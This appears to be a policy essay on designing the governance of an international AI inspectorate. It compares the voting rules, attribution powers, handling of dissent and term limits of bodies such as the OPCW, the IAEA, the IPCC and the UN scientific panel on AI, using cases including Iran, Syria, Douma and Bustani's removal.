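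States disagree about when they may request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must first exhaust all consultations. The European Union says the treaty only encourages consultation. The EU's reading is supported by the text, under which states "should, whenever possible" consult first, without prejudice to their right to an inspection. An accused state could still stall by arguing that consultations have not been exhausted, and the longer the procedure goes unused, the more dramatic the first request will look.

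Under the OPCW's default, a state that wants an inspection doesn't have to win a vote, but it still has to accuse another state. The secretariat may not start an investigation itself, as its director-general reminded member states in October 2025 (OPCW 2025). An AI treaty could adopt the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose and also let the secretariat request inspections, which would cover suspicions based on things no sensor can measure.

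That would give a captured director a way to harass companies, so it should be easier for the council to stop a request from the secretariat than one from a state. A simple majority would be a reasonable threshold. In the council of 24, the inspected state couldn't vote, so A and B together would fall one vote short of stopping an inspection in either bloc and would need the support of at least one unaligned government.

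### How the IAEA's Board divided over Iran

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting for or against. On 12 June 2025, it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). On 20 November, the board told Iran to cooperate fully and account for its enriched uranium, again by 19 votes to 3. Russia, China and Niger voted against and 12 members abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

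The Board had split almost the same way a year earlier, as USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* reports. Support grew only in 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
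| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Under a consensus rule, either Russia or China alone could have blocked all five resolutions. The sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) might have negotiated a milder text, but it is hard to imagine Russia and China accepting a formal finding of breach. The inspectors' reports would still have existed, but the Board could not have endorsed them.

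A two-thirds rule could have had the same effect, depending on how it treated abstentions. Every resolution would have passed if the rule required two thirds of the votes cast for or against, since even a 19 to 3 vote is 86% in favor. But two thirds of all 35 members is 24 votes, and no resolution got that many. The one in September 2026 came closest, with 23. A treaty can therefore make a finding almost impossible by counting members who abstain toward the total.

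The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) complained that the sponsors had exploited their numerical dominance on the Board in November. The complaint has some basis. Ten of the 19 states that voted for the June 2025 finding belong to NATO, going by the list in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), and Australia, Japan and South Korea are also American allies. But allies may vote together because they have read the same evidence. The June resolution relied on a report by IAEA staff and concerned nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites (Kyabram Free Press, *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*). We can't tell from the vote alone whether the majority followed the evidence or the sponsors.

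A stronger argument for consensus is that findings can lead a state to deny inspectors access. Iran responded to the June vote by announcing a new enrichment facility, and to the November vote by cancelling its agreement with the agency on resuming inspections. A resolution that Russia and China supported might have been harder for Iran to defy, but its wording would also have been weaker.

The September 2026 resolution referred Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Russia and China have vetoes there, so Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* describes the referral as symbolic. The resolution still recorded a judgement that the two countries would have vetoed in the Security Council. An AI body could likewise require a simple majority for findings and a larger one for penalties, so that a guilty state's ally could block the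 penalties but not the findings.

One Board member could not vote in September because it owed the agency money. Rules like this encourage states to pay, but they also give a rich government a cheap way to gain a vote by paying an friendly state's debts. If a council needs a set share of all its members to approve a decision, a member barred from voting has the same effect as a vote against. Under the test ban treaty, a state loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions, unless the members accept that circumstances beyond its control prevented it from paying.

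### Weighted votes

Powerful states like weighted voting because it prevents many small states from outvoting them. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is the clearest example. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the network alone but gave up some control to get the public relations benefits of an international organisation.

Votes at Intelsat depended on telephone traffic. New members together could take at most 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would always keep at least 50.5%. The members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required support from at least some Europeans. After 60 days, decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches needed the American votes plus only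 8.5%, which the United States could get without European support.

European governments could therefore delay those decisions for two months but not prevent them. A similar delay would be useful in an AI body, where a small group of states could have two weeks to present evidence against a finding before an ordinary majority decides. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network in 1971. From 1973 Intelsat's permanent rules limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system.

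The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, divides about 5% of its votes equally among members and bases the rest on the size of each member's economy. Important investment decisions need 70% of the votes. Amendments and changes to members' shares need 85%, so the United States, the only member with more than 15%, can block them, including a reduction in its own share. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes, and the 85% rule makes this hard to correct.

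An AI body that based votes on computing power would have this problem sooner, because countries' shares of it can change within a few years. The founders could require the body to recalculate the weights every two years by a published formula, without a vote. But states could then gain votes by building data centres, which would encourage construction that the body might have to restrain.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, rejected weighted voting. Its 36-member council is divided into four groups: four large mineral consumers, four investors in seabed mining, four mineral exporters, and 24 states drawn largely from developing countries. Most major decisions need two thirds of the council and at least a tie in every group. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision, which would take 13 states under an ordinary two-thirds rule. Decisions on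 sharing the profits need unanimity.

Even this protection did not bring in the United States, which Forethought says wanted weighted votes and refused to join. The voting rules are probably not the whole explanation, since American opponents of the underlying treaty have also objected to paying royalties to an international body, and the Senate has never approved the treaty. Still, the case suggests that a frontier state may reject a body even after the other members redesign the voting rules to attract it.

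ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, attracted both the United States and China. Each member's voting weight depends on its contribution, so the EU has about 46% of the vote and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have about 9% each. Electing the director, setting the budget and admitting members require unanimity. ITER is an encouraging example of rivals accepting equal shares in a weighted system, but its members have never had to vote on whether one of them was building something dangerous.

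Posner and Sykes suggest a newer system called quadratic voting, in which the credits a member must spend rise with the square of the number of votes it casts. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. A state that cares deeply about an issue can gain more influence over it, but dominating the council soon takes a great many credits. In an inspectorate, blocs would weaken this limit, because ten allies casting one vote each would spend only 10 credits in total, while a single state would spend 100 for the same ten votes. Posner and Sykes think the system may be too unusual for governments to adopt soon.

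### Consensus in practice

In Blake and Payton's dataset of international organisations, as summarised by Forethought, about 45% use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity. An AI inspectorate would deal with security but might want almost every country as a member, so the precedent for unanimity among security organisations may not suit one of its size.

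The written rules don't show how often members vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, examined 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus decision-making. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that many organisations have official voting rules but decide by consensus. The OPCW's council does this too, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, although its rules allow it to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

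A voting rule can influence the result even when it isn't used. A state that knows it would lose a vote has a reason to accept a compromise, while a state with a veto can wait. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both use this incentive at their full conferences, where members who can't agree get 24 hours to try again before two thirds of those present and voting can decide. Because procedural questions need fewer votes, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires members who disagree about whether a question is procedural to treat it as substantive, unless a two-thirds majority decides otherwise.

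There is some evidence that a true consensus rule makes organisations less effective. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed about 1,000 delegates from around 50 international organisations, and the delegates rated organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. They gave better ratings to organisations with autonomous secretariats and to those where diplomats argued over the merits instead of just bargaining. But these are delegates' opinions of their own organisations, and governments may choose consensus for the hardest problems, which would make the rule look worse than it is.

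States can also protect themselves from bad decisions by leaving. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. They argue that weak states see the right to leave as insurance against later decisions that harm them.

In an AI body, this insurance would be worth much more to a frontier state. If the United States left, the inspectors would lose access to most of the companies they were created to examine, while Kenya's departure would remove no frontier developers. An American threat to leave could therefore influence the council almost as much as a veto. The treaty could weaken the threat by requiring a year's notice and letting any inspection already under way finish.

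## Separating technical findings from political decisions

When a council votes on whether a developer broke the rules, a majority can deliberately give the wrong answer to a question of fact. The body's founders can reduce this risk by having experts state what happened and letting governments vote only on how to respond.

### From raw data to penalty

Suppose an AI inspectorate suspects an illegal training run. Its meters and recorders supply the raw data. A technical report concludes that a data centre carried out a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Investigators then attribute the run to a company and perhaps to a government that knew about it. The governing council decides how to respond, and member states impose a penalty, such as refusing to sell the company chips. Existing bodies differ in the stage at which they involve governments.

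| Body | What experts settle | Where governments come in |
|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | What the sensors recorded | Each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion |
| IAEA | What inspectors found | The Board decides whether a state broke its obligations |
| OPCW in Syria before 2018 | Whether someone used chemical weapons | The Security Council controlled the investigation into who did it |
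| OPCW in Syria since 2018 | Also who used them | Member states decide on the response |
| IPCC | The full chapters | Governments approve the summary |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The whole report | Governments appoint the members and discuss the report after publication |

AI inspectors who must judge whether a capability is dangerous could end up making policy, because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept. The council could instead set the criterion before anyone knows which company will fail it, so that inspectors only have to apply it. For example, the criterion could limit how much a model may help a novice with a dangerous laboratory task.

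### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with American and Russian support, set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two attacks. Findings against both sides are some evidence that neither controlled the investigators.

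The Security Council had to renew the mechanism's mandate, however, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that Russia did so on 24 October 2017, although 11 of the 15 members voted in favour. Two days later, the report on Khan Shaykhun blamed Syria, Russia's ally, and Russia then vetoed two more extensions, one of them for only 30 days. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia called for substantial reform of the mechanism, but its own proposal won just four votes. Some of Russia's criticisms had substance, since the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, but the veto allowed Russia to end the investigation without persuading other members that its methods were flawed.

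For several months, nobody had a mandate to assign blame for new attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission confirmed. The OPCW's director-general at the time called this a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. In June 2018, Britain and 30 other countries asked the conference of all OPCW members to give the secretariat that mandate.

The conference agreed by 82 votes to 24. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 152 participating states, so 46 voted neither for nor against. India, South Africa and the Philippines were among those voting against, so the opposition extended beyond Syria's allies.

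The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria and to report to the OPCW's council and the UN Secretary-General. In other countries, the OPCW may help to identify attackers only if the state where the attack took place asks, which a government that used chemical weapons on its own people is unlikely to do.

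Russia argued that member states could not create this power by an ordinary vote. Its formal response, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018), maintained that attribution belonged to the Security Council and that giving it to the OPCW would require amending the treaty. Supporters cited treaty articles that let the conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope and require the secretariat to report doubts about compliance. Their reading seems reasonable, but Russia had a point that states had joined without expecting the secretariat to assign blame. Requiring an amendment would also have restored Russia's veto, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by giving its secretariat the power from the start, with a mandate that doesn't need renewing.

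The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the OPCW's 41-member council condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3 (Washington Examiner, *International chemical weapons watchdog condemns Syria for deadly sarin and chlorine attacks*), with Russia, China and Iran voting against (TRT World). In April 2021 the full conference suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time it had done this to a member. The OPCW had now moved from evidence to a penalty without going through the Security Council, though only the Security Council could impose binding UN sanctions.

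### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The Fact-Finding Mission's final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two gas cylinders lay on or inside apartment buildings. The mission wasn't allowed to assign blame, but an engineering finding about how the cylinders got there could settle who was responsible. Rebels held the town and had no aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government's side had dropped them. If someone had placed them by hand, the rebels might have staged the scene.

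In May 2019 an internal assessment leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, considered it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks later published a June 2018 email in which a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. One of his objections was that the draft overstated the case for chlorine, since the samples contained only traces of the relevant compounds. Other leaked documents showed that toxicologists the team consulted had doubted that chlorine explained the victims' reported symptoms.

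The OPCW replied in February 2020, after outside investigators had looked into the leaks. It said Henderson had supported the mission in Syria but was never a member of it, and had written his assessment without authorisation or access to all the evidence. Whelan was a member, but he had not gone to Douma and had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report and said the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

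These are good reasons to give the two men's opinions less weight, but they don't show how the cylinders got there. The inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality, and the OPCW never held a public technical hearing where the dissenters and the people who wrote the report could answer each other.

The Investigation and Identification Team returned to the question in January 2023. It drew on 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and advice from outside specialists, and found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. It also considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged. Its analysis is much more thorough than either leaked document and makes the government's responsibility very likely. But the team belonged to the same secretariat that the dissenters had accused, so it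 was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted the secretariat.

The OPCW's power to attribute blame did little to reduce distrust among Syria's backers, who turned that distrust on its secretariat. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members failed to agree on a final document in November 2018, partly because of attribution. In October 2020, Western members of the Security Council blocked Russia's attempt to have José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, speak in support of the dissenters. They may have expected propaganda, but refusing to hear him made the OPCW's case look weaker than it was.

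The change was probably worth it for most other states, because no single government could prevent the findings, and 29 of the 41 council members were willing to act on the first one. An AI body should expect a similar result. Taking a decision away from governments also gives them a stronger reason to influence or discredit the officials who now make it.

### Scientific assessments

Governments have more say over the IPCC's reports than over the OPCW's findings. They agree on the outline, nominate authors and comment on drafts. They then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, while authors attend and can reject wording that the science doesn't support. Governments accept the underlying chapters as a whole and leave the wording to the authors.

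In April 2014, for example, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary. The figures stayed in the full report, so readers could see what the governments had removed. Line-by-line approval also makes it harder for a government to reject the conclusions later, since its own delegates agreed to them.

Chapters left to experts can still contain errors. In 2010 the IPCC admitted that one chapter had wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The larger problem for AI is speed. Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and says that its approval procedures have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A report on frontier AI would be out of date long before such a process ended.

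The UN's scientific panel on AI does not need governments to approve its reports. Its 40 members divided the work among seven groups, each covering a theme such as economics or security. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and volunteers from the groups formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings in about three months. It then issued the report on its own authority. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

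The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, told governments in June that this pushed the text towards the centre and that they should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A rule that weakens warnings helps anyone who wants the panel to play down a risk, because a few reluctant members can soften a sentence without publicly defending an alternative.

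The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, and it can't set or enforce rules. It also may not address military AI, including chemical and biological risks that fall within the military domain. The ban on prescribing policy helps keep science and politics apart. The military exclusion is harder to defend on those grounds, because it stops the panel from examining some of the facts. If an AI inspectorate had the same exclusion, a government could protect a data centre from scrutiny by calling it military.

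Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries when the UN created the panel, identifies several risks to its independence. Four of the 40 members work primarily for large American technology companies. UN agencies compete for money and mandates, so they may give the panel self-serving advice. Governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative support and didn't want its digital technology office to run the secretariat, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. The founding resolution also left the panel to write its own procedures. The short briefs the panel may publish between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny.

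The UN has partly addressed one of these concerns. The United Nations University employs the three people who help with drafting, but they report to the panel on the content. That should make it harder for an agency to slip its own views into the text, although staff whose next contract depends on the UN may still hesitate to offend it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, even though its mandate calls for documenting them. Ressa had told governments that members could refuse to support a formulation and that their dissent stayed visible. Both accounts could be true if the dissent was visible in the drafts but not in the published report. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from developers.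 Removing governments from the drafting does not reduce that reliance.

Oweke reports that developing countries asked for a limited role in guiding the panel and that richer countries firmly opposed this. States with few AI experts have more reason to fear that a panel will ignore them than that their own diplomats will corrupt it. A proposal by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) would have let an advisory council approve or amend reports by a two-thirds vote and add dissenting footnotes. The footnotes seem useful, but the power to amend would let a bloc rewrite the scientific findings. Governments could instead comment publicly on a draft. The panel would have to answer each comment but could reject it.

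Some AI executives have favoured keeping scientific assessment entirely separate from political power. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a fact-finding panel that would avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority. Without such authority, the panel would be less worth capturing, and companies might share more with it. The arrangement would also suit companies that preferred not to be regulated.

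### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a compute trigger that would take politics out of the earlier decision about whether to investigate, but they leave open how to calibrate it.

The EU already has a similar system for milder purposes. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer then has extra duties, but can try to rebut the presumption. Legislators set that threshold, and the European Commission can change it. An EU panel of up to 60 independent experts can also issue a "qualified alert" about a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. No government has to accuse anyone, but officials still decide whether to act on the alert.

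Technical staff in an international body could propose the threshold, and the council could accept or reject it once a year, before anyone knew whose data centre it would affect. Changes to the threshold should never apply to data already collected, so that nobody could use them to cancel an alarm.

A developer that knew the alarm threshold could stay just below it. If the threshold were a 20% jump in one month, the developer could add 15% every month and have more than five times as much computing after a year. The body would catch this if it also compared each reading with the one from a year earlier. A developer could also keep its chips busy with pointless work, then switch them to a secret training run without any jump in electricity use. The body would need random inspections to catch that.

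Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for developers to game but easier for the director to manipulate. The body could draw the exact number at random from a published range, publish a cryptographic commitment to it at the start of the year, and reveal the number at the end. Developers would not know the number in advance, and nobody could change it unnoticed.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the body checks 500 data centres every week, producing 26,000 readings a year. If one innocent reading in a thousand looks suspicious, there will be about 26 false alarms. If two developers cheat that year and the system has an 80% chance of catching each, it will raise only one or two real alarms. If the body inspected a site after every alarm, most of the roughly 28 visits would find no violation, and each would give spies an opportunity.

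A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cheats. The body would do better to ask the developer for a confidential explanation first and check it remotely, for example against repair records or a customer's contract. If this step cleared nine out of ten false alarms and wrongly cleared one in ten real alarms, the body would carry out about four inspections a year, and more than a third would find a violation. It would still catch about 72% of the cheats.

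Hackers could trigger false alarms at a rival's data centre, or a state could trigger them at its own until everyone stopped taking the system seriously. The body should therefore investigate repeated false alarms as possible tampering. It could also mix visits prompted by alarms with random ones, without announcing which were which, so that a visit alone wouldn't suggest guilt. An auditor would need to check the reason for each visit afterwards, because a director could otherwise harass a data centre and claim the visits were random.

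### Checks on a captured secretariat

All these arrangements give the secretariat more power, so others need a way to check its work, such as published dissents. In the Douma case, objections that began inside the organisation reached the public through leaks, which made them look suppressed whatever their merits. An AI body could let anyone who had worked on an investigation file a signed objection, including people who left before the final report. The people who wrote the report would have to answer in writing, and the body would publish the objection and the reply with any secrets removed.

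Disloyal inspectors could also misuse published dissents. If all six disloyal inspectors in the earlier example served the accused state, more than half the reports against it could carry a dissent. Readers would therefore have to judge each dissent by its reasons, and states without experts would need help to do so.

Raw data would let governments reach their own conclusions. The CTBTO gives its members access to everything its sensors record, so a dishonest secretariat could not easily hide an explosion. But host countries operate the stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data. The other members could see the gap but not what the stations would have recorded.

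An AI body couldn't circulate its raw data so freely, because the data might include training code or test questions. It could share electricity readings and chip counts with all members, perhaps after a delay, and let experts nominated by members examine the rest inside a neutral data centre. Many governments would still struggle to use this access. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Several states could share a team of analysts, but they would still lack independent analysis if one rich member paid for the team.

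Independent technical review would help those states more. The OPCW sends samples from its inspections to at least two approved laboratories, so no single laboratory can determine the result. An AI body could have two institutes from rival countries run the same tests on a model without seeing each other's results. The secretariat shouldn't choose the institutes or decide which evidence they receive, because a captured director could send them only harmless evidence.

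If the two institutes disagreed, or an inspector filed a serious dissent, a review panel could examine all the evidence and hear both sides. The council could approve a list of reviewers in advance and draw the panel from it by lot. A deadline of perhaps 30 days would stop an accused state from using the review to delay a decision. Urgent measures, such as preserving the developer's files, should continue during the review.

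## Term limits, rotation and conflict-of-interest rules

Reviews and published dissents can correct a finding after the secretariat has made it. The founders of an AI body can also make bad findings less likely by limiting how long people hold their posts, who may succeed them, and what else they may own or earn.

### What the rules are meant to prevent

A director who stays for twenty years will probably fill the senior posts with people who owe him their careers. If he favours one bloc, many of his managers will too, and they will remain after he leaves. Limits on length of service give other states a regular chance to change who holds these posts.

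Renewable terms give an official who wants reappointment a reason to please whoever decides on it, especially as the decision approaches. The official could do this without falsifying anything, for example by putting off an awkward inspection until after the vote.

Rotation rules address posts that one country has come to treat as its own. The UN General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* contrasts this rule with the UN's practice since 2007. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) lists departments whose leadership has stayed with one country: peacekeeping with France, political affairs with the United States, humanitarian affairs with Britain and counter-terrorism with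 Russia.

These are warning signs of capture, not proof of it. Two Swedes ran the IAEA consecutively from 1961 to 1997, Sigvard Eklund for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16. This broke every principle above, yet few people would say Sweden captured the agency.

### Who gets senior posts, and whether it matters

The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3% of the UN's membership but received more than 20% of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, according to the Global Observatory. Among the roughly 80 most senior UN posts each year from 1947 to 2007, a country's share of UN dues accounts for about 70% of the variation in its share of posts, while its share of world population accounts for only 11%.

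Small rich democracies hold the largest share of senior posts relative to their population. Since 1950 Sweden has had about 0.1% of the world's people and 4.3% of these posts, while China has averaged about 1% of them. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41% in 1965 and 45% in 2005, although their share of world population fell from 18% to 13%. Some of this may reflect merit, since the UN Charter puts competence and integrity ahead of geography and rich countries have more graduates. But diplomatic effort also seems to help. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

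A country that wins the top job also tends to gain staff lower down. Across 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, having a national as head or deputy head increased a country's professional staff by about 4% a year, enough to turn 100 professionals into about 120 after five years. Local support staff did not show a similar increase, and the increase in professional staff did not begin before the appointment, so the leader probably caused much of it. This happened partly because the leader's government gave the agency more voluntary funding, which helped its citizens get jobs there.

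There is much less evidence on whether the extra staff decided anything differently. The inquiry into the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq found that private parties commonly asked UN staff from their own countries for help, but this doesn't show that the staff gave it. In 1985 a US Senate committee claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, but the committee was hardly neutral, and officers could spy without slanting decisions. Agencies whose staff come from fewer countries also seem to perform worse, though this may be because weak agencies attract fewer applicants.

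An AI body has good reason to expect governments to compete for its posts, but weaker reason to assume that each official will serve their own government. A strict rule that no post may go to the same nationality twice in a row would at least prevent one country from keeping permanent control of a department. Allies could still take turns in a post, so for the few most powerful posts, such as the director and the head of inspections, the rule should also bar consecutive appointments from the same regional group.

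### Single, renewable and staggered terms

The OPCW's director-general serves four years and can be reappointed once. The IAEA's head also has a four-year term, with no limit on reappointment. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable six-year terms. Since 2010 they have served single nine-year terms, so that they would not depend on their governments for reappointment.

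Limiting the director to a single term removes the incentive to please governments in order to be reappointed, but not the incentive to please them in order to get another job. The candidacy of Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, for UN Secretary-General illustrates this second incentive, which may be stronger for a director who has to leave. Member states also lose an easy way to remove a mediocre director and can't keep an excellent one. A single term still looks worthwhile for an inspectorate, because reappointment gives the most leverage to the states with the most to hide. A term of six or seven years would give the director time to learn the job. The treaty could also bar the director from campaigning for another international post while in office.

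Staggering the terms of an expert panel or council can make it harder for an outside group to capture a majority but easier to capture some of the seats. Suppose a panel has 40 members with three-year terms, and the group has an independent one in five chance of controlling each round of appointments. If the panel replaces all its members at once, the group will control the whole panel 20% of the time. If the panel replaces a third of them each year, the group needs to have controlled at least two of the last three rounds to hold a majority, which will happen about 10% of the time. But it will hold at least some seats 49% of the time.

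Staggered terms suit a panel that decides by majority better than one that works by consensus, because under consensus a few members can water down a warning. They also keep two thirds of the members in place each year, so the panel doesn't have to relearn its job. Staggering would help less if whoever controlled one selection could more easily control the next, as a great power probably could.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

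All 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve the same term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), neither allows nor forbids reappointment. It lets the Assembly decide on the panel's future in a review during the session that begins in September 2027. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments well before their terms end.

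The resolution requires members to serve in a personal capacity, excludes UN employees, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The caps prevent a single state or company from dominating the panel, but they do little to stop a group of states or companies from doing so. Eleven allied countries with two members each would have a majority, and ten companies with two employees each would fill half of the 40 seats. The resolution also calls for geographical balance, which should prevent the first outcome, but it sets no limit on the total number of members from industry.

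More than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applicants. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names to the Assembly, one for each seat. Governments could nominate candidates but didn't choose among them. Oweke reports that developing countries had wanted a larger part in nominations. Limiting governments' role makes it harder for them to place loyalists, but it leaves most of the power with UN officials, including some from agencies that compete with one another for AI work.

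The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but its members disagreed more openly about whom to appoint. In February 2026 it approved the list of appointees by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour.

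The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach and objected that the UN had chosen it opaquely. No selection rule could satisfy someone who thinks the UN shouldn't be doing this at all, and including two Americans, the most the rules allow, evidently didn't change the US position. The complaint about secrecy is easier to answer. The selection criteria were already public, since the resolution lists them, but the UN could also have published a longer shortlist and brief reasons for each choice.

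Ukraine abstained because of one Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Voting on each name separately would have let states oppose him without abstaining on the other 39. It would also have let a majority reject any expert whose views it disliked, so a single vote on the whole list is probably the less harmful option.

### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, member states unanimously reappointed him until May 2005. He could not serve a third term, so governments could no longer influence him by offering or refusing reappointment. But in early 2002 the United States began trying to remove him.

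Washington accused Bustani, the head of the OPCW, of mismanagement. An American official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy (Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). The OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on chronic underfunding. The American ambassador conceded that Bustani was not solely responsible for the financial problems (Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*).

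Another motive was Iraq, which Bustani was trying to bring into the chemical weapons treaty. That would have sent his inspectors there while the American government was making its case for war. John Bolton, a State Department official, ran the campaign to remove Bustani. His former deputy Avis Bohlen told the Associated Press in 2005 that the effort to bring in Iraq made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. Bolton had said that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's job. The complaints about management may also have been sincere, since Bohlen and a colleague said the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton.

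The United States first asked the OPCW's council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, but needed 28, two thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, where two thirds of those voting for or against would be enough. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

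| Way of counting | Votes needed | Votes for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes cast for or against (the rule used) | 37 of 55 | 48 |
| Two thirds of members able to vote who took part | 66 of 98 | 48 |
| Two thirds of all member states | 97 of 145 | 48 |

The outcome therefore depended on how the conference counted abstentions. The Acronym Institute reports that there had been confusion beforehand about which rule applied, and the treaty could not settle it because it had no rule for removing a director. The OPCW's legal adviser had concluded that nobody could dismiss Bustani mid-term. Bustani circulated that opinion to the conference in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), to no effect.

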